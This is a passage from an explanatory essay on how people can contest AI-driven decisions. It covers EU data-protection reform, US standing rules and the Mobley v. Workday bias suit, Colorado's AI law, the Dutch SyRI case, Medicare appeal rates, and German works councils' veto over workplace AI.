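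The proposals on access requests could do more damage. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could demand a free first copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. The Commission would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. It would also lower the burden of proving that a request is excessive. An employer could then argue that a driver only wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

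The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), drops that test. A company would have to show that the person had an abusive intention, such as offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. But another of the draft's examples is a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Every driver who looks for evidence hopes to affect a lawsuit, so a hostile employer could try to stretch that phrase to cover their requests.

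| Rules | When may software decide alone? | When may a company refuse an access request? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR now | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | If the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |
| Commission's proposal | In the same cases, and a contract can qualify even if a person could have decided | Also if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection |
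| Council draft, June 2026 | As in the Commission's proposal, but still framed as a right of the individual | Also if the company can show an abusive intention |
| British law | Usually, if the company provides safeguards | If the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive |

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The June draft is a guide to that position but may differ from it, since the Council's texts changed considerably during the year. In April, for example, the presidency proposed deleting an article on using personal data to develop AI. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October position contains such an article.

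Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely preserved the safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Once Parliament has a position, it will negotiate with the Council, and the current GDPR applies until those negotiations produce a law.

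### Can a deployer capture an individual right?

Two of the six routes to capture mostly don't apply here. A bank can't choose which applicants will contest a refusal, and those applicants don't depend on it for a budget. It could offer one applicant money to keep quiet, but thousands of others would still have the same rights.

The bank controls most of the information, though. It receives the request, decides what to send and writes the explanation, so it is the first to judge its own conduct. It also has some control over the agenda, because it initially decides whether Article 22 applies. If a clerk approves each refusal, the bank can say that the software didn't decide alone. New York City's employers had the same discretion under the city's hiring law.

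Dependence on the company being challenged is a greater problem at work than at a bank. A driver who demands an explanation from Uber also relies on Uber for the next trip. Organisations like Worker Info Exchange can handle the paperwork, but the company still learns the driver's name. In any setting, a challenge can exhaust the person who brings it, as the Austrian customer's years in court show.

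A deployer can also satisfy the people who complain without fixing the system. Suppose a fault in the bank's model causes 800 wrongful refusals a year, and 16 of those applicants contest them. If reconsidering a case costs €200, the bank can satisfy all 16 for €3,200, while repairing the model might cost €100,000. The bank saves money by correcting the 16 cases and leaving the fault in place, and the people who might have exposed it have less reason to pursue it.

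A data protection authority can go further and demand all the information it needs from the bank. If necessary, it can forbid the bank to use the data in this way. A complaint from Teresa could start an investigation, and she could go to court if the authority ignored her. But the authority decides how widely to investigate, and it might get Teresa her loan without examining the other 799 refusals.

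## Who can take an AI system to court or appeal its decisions?

A data protection authority can settle Teresa's complaint without changing the other 799 refusals. A court can hear all 800 people's claims together and can sometimes order the bank to stop using the model. But a court acts only if someone brings a case, and the law often prevents people harmed by an AI system from doing so.

### Standing and the right to sue

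Suppose for now that Calder is an American city. Teresa needs both a right of action and standing before a federal judge will look at the fraud model. A right of action means that some law lets a private person sue over this kind of wrong. New York City's hiring law, for example, gives applicants no such right. Standing means that the wrong hurt her personally.

To have standing, Teresa must have suffered a concrete injury, Calder must have caused it, and the court must be able to remedy it. The withheld payment is an injury. Causation is harder to prove, because Calder will say that the investigator withheld the money and the model only picked out her file. She can answer that the investigator would not have opened her file if the model hadn't picked it out.

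The court could award Teresa damages for the late fees on her rent, but to get an order against the model, she would have to show that it is likely to harm her again. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had put in a chokehold seek a ban on chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they would probably do it to him again. If Teresa has her money and doesn't expect to reapply, she may not be able to show future harm either. A lawsuit can therefore compensate someone without letting them stop the system.

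### 8,185 people and a terrorist list

The credit agency TransUnion sold lenders a product that warned them if a customer's name matched one on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The product compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion after a car dealer saw such a warning and refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same alert in their files.

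In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that people can seek damages in federal court only if a violation has concretely harmed them, according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. The 1,853 people whose alerts it had sent to third parties could sue over the error, but the other 6,332 could not. According to the Federalist Society, a plaintiff's harm must resemble one that American courts have traditionally recognised. A false terrorist alert resembles defamation only if a lender sees it.

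The plaintiffs also complained about the letters TransUnion sent them. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the letters broke rules meant to help consumers find and correct mistakes before lenders see them. Only Ramirez could sue over the letters, because nobody else had shown that they even opened theirs, as SCOTUSblog reports. So a legal right to an explanation may be of little use in federal court to someone who can't show that a bad explanation harmed them.

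Suppose a data error raised the scores of 2,000 Calder applicants and pushed 300 of them over the threshold of 70. Under the reasoning in TransUnion, if the city withheld payments from the 300, they could sue, but the other 1,700 couldn't. This is a defensible rule for compensation, since the 1,700 have lost nothing. But it makes lawsuits a poor substitute for an audit, which would try to find all 2,000 wrong scores before they cost anyone money.

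Barker (2021) reports in *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion* that Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the Court had, for the first time, barred a group of people whom Congress had allowed to sue. The ruling leaves some other routes open, because the majority accepted that a person facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm may seek an order to prevent it, and state courts set their own rules on standing.

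### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none. He sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. According to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, his suit is the first proposed class action to target AI screening software so broadly. Experts told Reuters that such cases may be rare because many applicants don't know when an employer uses AI.

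Workday is the developer, and the employers who use its software are the deployers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. If that theory holds, job applicants can bring one case against the developer instead of hundreds against its customers.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally certified a collective action on the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, this let the plaintiffs notify people in a similar position and invite them to join. More than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs now also want to represent classes of applicants, which would normally cover everyone who didn't opt out.

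Much of the argument has been about who may sue for what. The age claim relies on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even unintentionally. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age law doesn't give job applicants this protection, and cited two appeal courts that agreed, according to HR Dive. Lin ruled against the company and in July refused to let it appeal immediately, as a chronology in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* shows. In June she allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history.

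On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the classes and break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and the company argues that for most of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" of this. It also argues that employers make the decisions and that each sets up the tools differently. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. She has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

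Workday's strongest argument is that applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Rejection alone is therefore poor evidence that software was responsible. But the comparison doesn't show that the software had no effect. If a tool raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 80% to 90%, many applicants to both groups of employers would still report the same outcome, and only the employers' records could reveal the difference.

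The case also shows why it can matter that private people may sue. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, supported Mobley early on. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact. If only the agency could have enforced the law, the theory would probably have disappeared from cases like this one, but Mobley could continue his own suit.

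### Rights that only the attorney general can enforce

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. From January 2027, the new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires companies to tell people when an AI system will materially influence a decision about a job, a loan, housing or certain other services. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role.

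The person can then correct wrong facts, but not a score or a prediction. They can also ask for a human review, which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law is unusually specific about the reviewer, who must look at the underlying evidence, have authority to change the decision and not default to the system's output. If followed, these requirements would directly address automation bias.

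But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. If a lender ignored Teresa's request for a review, she could complain to the attorney general but couldn't sue under this law, although she might have a claim under another one. The original AI Act also left enforcement to the attorney general, so replacing it didn't take away anyone's right to sue.

Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A lender that carelessly neglected its duties could therefore wait for a warning and then comply without paying a fine. The advantage of this arrangement is that the attorney general doesn't have to find a plaintiff for every fault.

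The law covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention, so Calder might escape it altogether. The exclusion mentions controls required by state or federal law, so a court might read it narrowly, but Calder would certainly try to use it. Applicants would then have more rights against a system that recommended refusing them benefits because they earned too much than against one that flagged them for possible fraud.

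### Four questions for Calder

Gaikwad and colleagues place Colorado's law between a duty that only an agency can enforce and a right that a person can enforce in court. To study how such rules develop in North Carolina, they interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before it published its AI roadmap in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of 18 other states, so the study is much better evidence about North Carolina than about anywhere else.

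Gaikwad and colleagues test any rule with four questions: whom the AI affects, which harms the government tracks, where people can complain, and who has the power to correct a mistake. A government can answer the first two and still give people no way to complain or get a mistake corrected. North Carolina's agencies keep inventories of their AI systems and must notify people whom a system may affect, but no one can enforce the duty to notify. Gaikwad and colleagues found no rule in force that gave people a specific right to challenge the state's use of AI.

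Benefit claimants there have an ordinary right of appeal, first to the county, then to the state and finally to a court. They can also see their case file. But a claimant who doesn't know that a model was involved has little reason to ask about it.

Suppose Calder lists its model in a public register, reports how much overpayment it finds and lets people appeal if the city refuses them benefits. Its answers to the four questions would look like this:

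| Question | Calder's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Benefit applicants | Single parents, whom the model wrongly flags more often |
| What harm is tracked? | Overpayments | Weeks without money for people whose applications were correct |
| Where can a person complain? | An appeals office, after a refusal | Any way to challenge a referral or a delay |
| Who has authority to correct it? | The appeals office can reverse a refusal | Anyone outside the benefits office who can change the model |

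Teresa can't use the appeals office at all, because Calder hasn't refused her anything. It has only made her wait.

The questions test what the rules allow, but an office with the authority to correct a fault may never use it. Gaikwad and colleagues also warn of "legitimacy before protection", the risk that inventories and published plans may persuade legislators that somebody is already overseeing AI, making a right to challenge it seem less urgent. They haven't shown that this happened in North Carolina, whose roadmap sets March 2027 as the date for telling claimants about AI in benefits decisions. But a notice requirement based on official policy is easy to withdraw. In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to give people notice, and it dropped the requirement in April 2025.

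### Suing on behalf of other people

European law relies less on an injured person being willing to sue. If Calder were back in the EU, Article 80 of the GDPR would let Teresa authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for her. It also lets each country decide whether such organisations may act without anyone's authorisation. In 2022 the CJEU held that a German consumer federation could sue Meta without authorisation and without identifying a particular person whose data rights the company had infringed.

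The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, goes further for consumers. Every EU country must let approved organisations sue businesses for breaking certain laws, including the GDPR, and seek compensation or an order to stop. An organisation that seeks only the order doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money. This would help Teresa against the bank that refused her loan. It wouldn't help her as a cleaner, because workers aren't consumers. It probably wouldn't help her as a benefit claimant either, because a city paying social assistance isn't acting as a business.

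American organisations can sue for their members too, but normally at least one member must have standing. The 6,332 people whose alerts stayed inside TransUnion's files therefore couldn't have gained standing by forming an association.

The best European example is the case against SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to select people for investigation. The government kept its risk model secret, so outsiders could not easily show that it had wrongly flagged a particular person. A group of organisations, including privacy campaigners and a national council of benefit clients, sued the state together with two well-known writers. Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect interests that other people have in common.

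In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found SyRI too opaque for anyone to check. The organisations didn't have to prove that SyRI made mistakes, because its secrecy was a large part of the case.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI and advises campaigners to argue about people's procedural rights, not only technical faults. SyRI shows that this can work because campaigners need the deployer's records to prove a technical fault, but can use the lack of records as evidence of secrecy.

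The judgment stopped SyRI nationwide, which is as close to a veto as a lawsuit gets. But the organisations could block it only by convincing judges that it broke the law, and the government remained free to try again with a more open system. Amsterdam was piloting Smart Check three years later.

### Do people use appeals?

An appeal is cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, and needs no lawyer. There are unusually good figures on how many people appeal in American health insurance. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the country's public insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

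Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals partly or fully succeeded. The share of denials appealed has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but hardly changed between 2023 and 2024.

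KFF published newer figures in August 2026 for decisions made in 2025. They come from 14 insurers with 69% of Medicare Advantage members, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. These insurers denied 12% of requests, and 67% of appealed decisions were overturned, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. Appeals were still rare. The earlier figures come from different data, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win.

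In 2024, roughly 470,000 denials led to an appeal, and about 380,000 of those appeals succeeded. Another 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. The share of these that were wrong was probably lower than the four in five overturned on appeal, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even one in ten was wrong, about 360,000 more people went without something their insurer should have covered, almost as many as won their appeals.

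These figures are almost no use for judging whether AI makes good decisions. They don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't, and an insurer may reverse a decision because a doctor sent better paperwork, not because the original reasoning was faulty. Appeals were also rare in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, where people appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022. Low use seems to be a general weakness of appeals, including appeals of decisions made with AI.

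The right to contest a decision is a poor replacement for an audit. If Calder measured its model's accuracy by counting successful appeals, it would miss most of the errors. The count could also be biased, because the people who don't appeal may be the ones with the least time and the worst health.

AI may also make appealing easier, since a chatbot can turn a denial letter and a medical file into a draft appeal in minutes. Researchers would have to compare similar patients with and without such a tool to find out whether it helps, because people who seek one out may already have stronger cases. The tool also can't help people who don't know there is anything to appeal.

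### Cost, delay, settlement and secrecy

A deployer can't choose the judge or cut the judge's salary, so courts resist some forms of capture better than a claimants' panel would. But private companies can sometimes avoid the courts. An American employer or bank may use contracts that send disputes to a private arbitrator and bar people from bringing claims as a group. The Supreme Court has upheld such terms for consumers and employees.

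The ban on group claims is often the more valuable part for the deployer. Suppose Teresa lost $300 in late fees, and an expert would charge $100,000 to find the fault in Calder's model. No sensible lawyer would take her case on its own. If 800 people each lost $300, their claims would total $240,000, and a joint case might be worth bringing. The deployer doesn't have to influence the judge if it can keep those claims separate. This is why the March 2027 hearing matters so much, even though it won't decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

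By then the Mobley case will be four years old. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, and two of the three features now in dispute came from that company, so the software has changed considerably since Mobley sued. Workday did not cause all of the delay. In January Lin said that evidence suggested the applicants' own lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The lawyers disputed this and said they were in talks with other firms about joining the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026). People who rely on a group lawsuit depend on representatives they seldom chose, much as claimants on a panel do.

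Settlement can end a case before anyone learns whether the system was at fault. Calder might offer Teresa $20,000 for her $300 claim before the court certified a class. She owes rent and would be foolish to refuse, but the other 799 people would have to start again. Once a federal court certifies a class, a judge must approve any settlement of the class's claims, which gives its members some protection. Even then, a settlement could pay everyone without changing the model, and it would leave no ruling for the next claimant to rely on.

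Secrecy has been the most serious problem in the Workday case. The applicants asked for the results of the company's bias tests, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

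The applicants also asked for data on the people who had applied to Workday's customers. The judge found that Workday had no legal right to demand this data from the customers and so couldn't be made to produce it. Some of the customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday. In November, Workday pointed out that the applicants' expert had not analysed age, because the data the applicants had obtained didn't include it.

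Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm that advises employers, recommend that their clients have lawyers direct bias testing. A company that does this can find out that its model discriminates and still have a good chance of keeping the results from the people it harmed. One reason for the judge's decision was that Workday hadn't submitted the test data to a regulator, so a law requiring developers to submit such data would make this secrecy harder to defend.

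## How does codetermination give employees a veto over AI at work?

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and more than three years later his expert still lacks the data to analyse age. German employees, by contrast, can ask for information about an AI system through their elected works council before their employer switches it on. For many systems that monitor or rate staff, the employer also needs the council's agreement. This arrangement, called codetermination, comes closer than any other existing one to giving the people subject to a system a veto over it.

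Suppose Teresa's cleaning company is in Germany, employs 600 people and manages them all from one office. It wants software that rates every cleaner from 1 to 5 on speed, punctuality and customer complaints. The software would give the best shifts to the highest-rated cleaners and recommend whom to promote to supervisor. A workforce of that size elects eleven members to a works council for four years, and two of them can work full time for the council on their normal pay.

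### From the first plan to an agreement

Section 90 of the *Works Constitution Act*, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, requires the company to tell the council about its plan in good time and hand over the necessary documents. The company must then discuss the effects on the cleaners with the council early enough to take its objections into account. If the council had no other powers, the company could hear those objections and still buy the software.

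The council can also bring in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but since 2021 section 80(3) has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, so the company can't object that a council member already knows about computers. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the German technology industry association Bitkom, points out that the two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what they will examine and what they will cost. If the company refuses, the council can ask a labour court to give consent in the company's place.

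The council's right to information is not quite a right to an audit, because the company must give the council the documents it has but doesn't have to create new ones. If the company has never compared the ratings of part-time and full-time cleaners, the council can't use this right to demand the comparison. But the council can refuse to agree to the software until the company makes the comparison.

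The company needs the council's approval for parts of its plan. Section 94(2) covers general criteria for assessing staff, such as a rule that speed counts for half the rating. Section 95 covers guidelines for choosing whom to hire, promote, transfer or dismiss, and paragraph 2a makes clear that the council keeps its right of approval when the company uses AI to help draft them. In an establishment with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand such guidelines if the company has none.

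The most important provision is section 87(1) no. 6, which covers technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". German courts have long read "designed to" as "able to", so the company would need the council's agreement even if it promised never to look at individual ratings.

| Step | What the company must do | What the council can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (section 90) | Explain the plan and discuss its effects | Object |
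| Examination (section 80) | Hand over existing documents and pay for an agreed expert | Examine the system |
| Rating criteria (section 94) | Get approval | Veto |
| Promotion guidelines (section 95) | Get approval | Veto |
| Monitoring technology (section 87) | Reach agreement before using it | Veto |
| Deadlock (sections 76 and 87) | Accept the conciliation committee's decision | Accept it too |

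### How a neutral chair can overrule the council

If the council refuses to agree to the software, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on a neutral chair or have a labour court appoint one. The chair abstains from the first vote and joins a second only if the first produces no majority, so the chair decides if each side's members vote together. The committee's decision replaces the agreement, but a court can overturn it if the committee exceeds its discretion.

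The cleaners' council therefore has a veto in the sense that the company can't use the software without either the council's consent or a ruling by a neutral body. In *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a toolkit for personnel executives, Brenscheidt (2026) also calls codetermination a veto. He contrasts it with the duties to inform and consult in France and Britain, where the employer can ultimately go ahead over the council's objection.

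The committee can also allow the software on conditions. Suppose both sides expect the committee to let the company rate cleaners but not use the ratings to allocate shifts. The council then has little reason to hold out for a complete ban, or the company to insist on allocating shifts by rating. Agreeing to those terms now would spare both sides months of proceedings. So the possibility of being overruled affects negotiations even when neither side calls the committee.

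If the company switches the software on without asking the council, the council can't switch it off, because the Act forbids it to interfere in management by acting alone. But it can ask a labour court for an injunction suspending the software until the company has followed the procedure. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), an overview by a law firm, adds that a court may decide that employees didn't have to follow instructions based on the system. The council can also claim its rights over monitoring software that the company installed before the cleaners had a council.

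To challenge the ratings, the council needs to show only that the company bypassed its rights, though it must also show urgency if it wants an interim order. It can therefore use its veto before anyone knows whom the software will harm. An American plaintiff, by contrast, would need a concrete injury to challenge the ratings in federal court.

### ChatGPT in Hamburg

The veto over technology depends on whether a system can monitor employees, not on how much it will change their work. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court considered a case in which an employer had let its staff use ChatGPT and similar tools. The employer was a global medical technology manufacturer, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). Employees used the tools voluntarily, through a web browser, with private accounts they paid for themselves. The group-wide works council wanted an interim injunction forcing the employer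 to block ChatGPT.

The court refused. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, explain that the employer had no access to the private accounts, so it couldn't use them to monitor anyone. The browser's records could show who had used ChatGPT, but the employer and the council already had an agreement on browsers. The council also objected to the employer's guidelines on using AI, since rules on employees' conduct need its agreement. The court held that these guidelines only told people how to do their work, which an employer may decide alone.

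The court said that the employer still had to inform and consult the council about AI, but that breaking those duties wouldn't justify an injunction. Without a right of codetermination, the council had no quick way to stop the employer.

This was one decision by a lower court on unusual facts. If the employer had provided the accounts, it might have been able to see who was using ChatGPT and how often. Schulke and Papke accept that company accounts would need a different legal assessment. The cleaning company's software is clearly subject to codetermination, because its purpose is to rate individual cleaners.

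The line still leads to odd results. A company needs the council's agreement for an electronic door lock that records who enters, but may not need it for software that takes over the work of half the office and records nothing about individual employees. If the job losses were large enough to count as an operational change, the company would have to negotiate with the council. The council could force the company to accept a social plan, which might compensate people who lost their jobs, but couldn't force the company to keep them.

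In December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court also held that a council can't use section 87(1) no. 6 to force an employer to agree to data protection terms, as Gehrmann and colleagues report. Councils often want an agreement to fix where the employer stores personal data and when it deletes them. Under this ruling, the cleaners' council can't obtain those terms from a conciliation committee if the company refuses, though the company must still obey data protection law. *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), by the German law firm GÖRG, describes data protection as what employers and councils usually argue about. The ruling could therefore shorten many negotiations, but also reduce the councils' influence.

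### What an agreement on AI contains

Many companies publish principles for AI without negotiating them. In 2018, for example, Deutsche Telekom adopted ethical guidelines in which it promised to keep control of its AI systems. A works agreement can make the same promise binding. Under section 77 of the Act, a works agreement applies directly to everyone it covers, and employees can't sign away their rights under it unless the council consents. If the company broke an agreement that gave cleaners the right to challenge a rating, Teresa could rely on the agreement herself.

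Some agreements cover one system, and others set general rules for all of a company's AI. A works council can use the conciliation committee to get an agreement on a specific monitoring system, but Gehrmann and colleagues note that it can't force an employer to sign a general AI agreement. They recommend that agreements cover employees' rights, training, working conditions, limits on monitoring, the council's powers of inspection and a procedure for disputes, among other topics. *Muster Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, adopts the EU AI Act's broad definition of AI and covers all employees except executives.

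Brenscheidt advises companies to define an agreement's scope by what a system does rather than by its product name, which may soon be out of date. The agreement should specify which uses of performance data are forbidden, who may see the data and for how long. He thinks it unrealistic to promise that a person will review every decision. Instead, a company should list the decisions that require human review, such as rejecting a job candidate, and make managers record their reasons when they accept an AI rating unchanged. Requiring reasons is a sensible response to automation bias, because it makes agreeing with the software at least as much work as disagreeing.

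In the agreement, employees' representatives can also help decide how to test the software for bias and what happens if it fails. Suppose the cleaners' council gets a clause that suspends the software if it gives any group the lowest rating more than 1.25 times as often as everyone else. In the first test, the software gives that rating to 40 of 400 full-time cleaners (10%) and 30 of 200 part-time cleaners (15%). The ratio is 1.5, so the company has to stop using it. New York's hiring law sets no such limit and lets the employer alone choose the auditor.

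An employer can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. But on matters that a conciliation committee could decide, the terms continue to apply until a new agreement replaces them. So if the cleaning company signed the clause to get the software approved, it couldn't free itself from the clause just by cancelling the agreement the following year.

### Months of negotiation

Employers complain most about how long this takes. GÖRG says that negotiations over software typically take months and delay new technology. Brenscheidt observes that AI changes faster than codetermination moves. If every retrained model required a new negotiation, an agreement could be obsolete before anyone signed it. The delay also gives the council leverage. If the cleaning company expected the software to save €20,000 a month, six months of talks would cost it €120,000, so it might offer the council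 something unrelated to AI to finish sooner.

The usual reply is that companies lose less time if they involve the council early. Brenscheidt, who advises employers, tells them to do so before they decide to buy anything. He reports shorter negotiations and fewer disputed points at companies that brief the council on AI before any particular system comes up. *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from the Bochum research centre HUMAINE, likewise argues that introducing AI jointly works better. This is plausible, but companies that brief their councils early probably got on better with them to begin with. To deal with constant updates, Brenscheidt suggests an agreement that requires renegotiation for material changes and only notice for the rest.

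In July 2026 Covington reported that Germany's governing coalition had asked employers' associations and unions to develop proposals for introducing AI faster while respecting codetermination. The changes might include amendments to the Act.

### Does codetermination discourage investment?

Economists call one version of the employers' worry the hold-up problem. If employees can block a machine after the company has paid for it, they can demand a share of the gains in return for their consent. A company that expects this may not buy the machine.

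The best-known German test of this theory concerns employees' seats on company boards. These boards discuss the company's strategy and are separate from works councils, which negotiate about matters such as shifts and software. German companies with more than 500 employees generally have to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the share rises to half, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break ties.

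In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a reform that removed the one-third rule for smaller stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for those founded earlier. They compared companies founded shortly before and after that date. Because the law depended on the founding date, companies couldn't later choose which group they fell into. Employee seats had no detectable effect on wages, and if anything, companies with them invested more.

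This is good evidence against hold-up in the boardroom, but not much evidence about the veto over software. Employees with a third of the board seats can always lose the vote. A works council has more power to hold up a purchase, because managers can't outvote it on the limited set of subjects where section 87 gives it rights.

In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed research on both kinds of codetermination and found zero or small positive effects on companies and workers. They also found that national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s had no effect on the wider economy. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. These findings should reassure employers who fear economic damage and disappoint anyone who expects codetermination to change much by itself.

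Studies of technology are more directly relevant, and their findings conflict. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces to examine whether works councils hinder or encourage digital technology. Workplaces with a council had less digital technology on average, after adjusting for other differences between workplaces. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils seemed to encourage its use. This suggests that councils judge technology partly by what it does for the employees they represent, since a machine that lifts heavy loads is easier to welcome than one that monitors workers' output.

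*Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2022) covers more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries. Those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software. But many of these representatives had only a right to be consulted, so the result can't show that a veto is harmless. Both studies also compare workplaces that may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Well-run companies, for instance, might be quicker to buy robots and to accept a council. There is little evidence that works councils do serious economic damage, but nobody has isolated the effect of the veto over monitoring technology, let alone over AI.

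### Buying the council's goodwill

An employer that dislikes the veto might try to influence the people who hold it. Volkswagen's managers secretly rewarded Klaus Volkert, who chaired its works council until 2005. Peter Hartz, the personnel director, approved nearly €2 million in special bonuses for him over about a decade, and the company also paid for private trips and prostitutes. Hartz received a suspended prison sentence in 2007, and a court sent Volkert to prison in 2008.

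The payments were a form of personal reward, one of the six routes to capture. The convictions proved that the payments were made, but not that they changed any particular decision by the council. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the affair is therefore clearer evidence of attempted capture than of successful capture. Employees still had good reason to distrust agreements that Volkert had signed.

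The law tries to prevent such payments by treating council membership as an unpaid office. Members keep their normal wages while they do council work. The company may not pay them less than colleagues with a comparable career, and it may neither penalise nor favour them for holding office. These rules are hard to apply because a member's proper wage depends on the career they would otherwise have had. A mechanic who has chaired a council for twenty years might have become a senior manager or might still be a mechanic. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the acquittals of four Volkswagen managers accused of overpaying later council members, and parliament clarified the pay rules in 2024.

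Siemens influenced council elections by secretly financing AUB, an employee association that competed with the trade union IG Metall and was friendlier to management. Between 2001 and 2006 Siemens paid about €30 million through firms belonging to the association's head, Wilhelm Schelsky, who received a prison sentence in 2008. In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that secretly funding candidates in this way broke the law against influencing council elections.

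In the Siemens affair, the company used money to influence the choice of members. Employees voted freely, but they didn't know that their employer was paying for one side's campaign. A claimants' panel in Calder could have the same problem if the software company secretly funded one of the groups competing for seats. Elections help prevent an employer from appointing an oversight body's members, but voters also need to know who is funding the candidates.

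The council is better protected against threats. Except in exceptional cases such as the closure of the workplace, an employer can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct, and only with the council's consent or a court order replacing it. The employer pays for the council, its expert and the conciliation committee, and the Act forbids the council to collect contributions from employees. Gujarat's factories also paid their auditors, but German employers can't choose the council's members or lawfully withhold necessary funds because they dislike its decisions.

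Any employee can also propose a topic for the council's agenda, and the council must discuss it within two months if 5% of the workforce supports the proposal. In the cleaning company, 30 employees could put the treatment of part-time cleaners on the agenda.

The veto is weakest where the employer controls the information. Brenscheidt says that councils depend on the employer's willingness to disclose and often get only general descriptions of an AI system. Sometimes the employer doesn't understand the system either, because the vendor keeps its workings secret. The Act also forbids council members to reveal trade secrets that the employer has expressly declared confidential. If the company did this with the rating formula, the council might know the formula but couldn't show it to the cleaners. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member to have access to such information. Without it, the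 cleaners would find it hard to judge whether their council had given in too easily.

Council members also risk exhaustion, since they often negotiate over several AI systems while dealing with restructuring and redundancies. The two full-time members at the cleaning company would help, but a company with fewer than 200 employees doesn't have to release any member completely from their regular work.

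### The people with no vote

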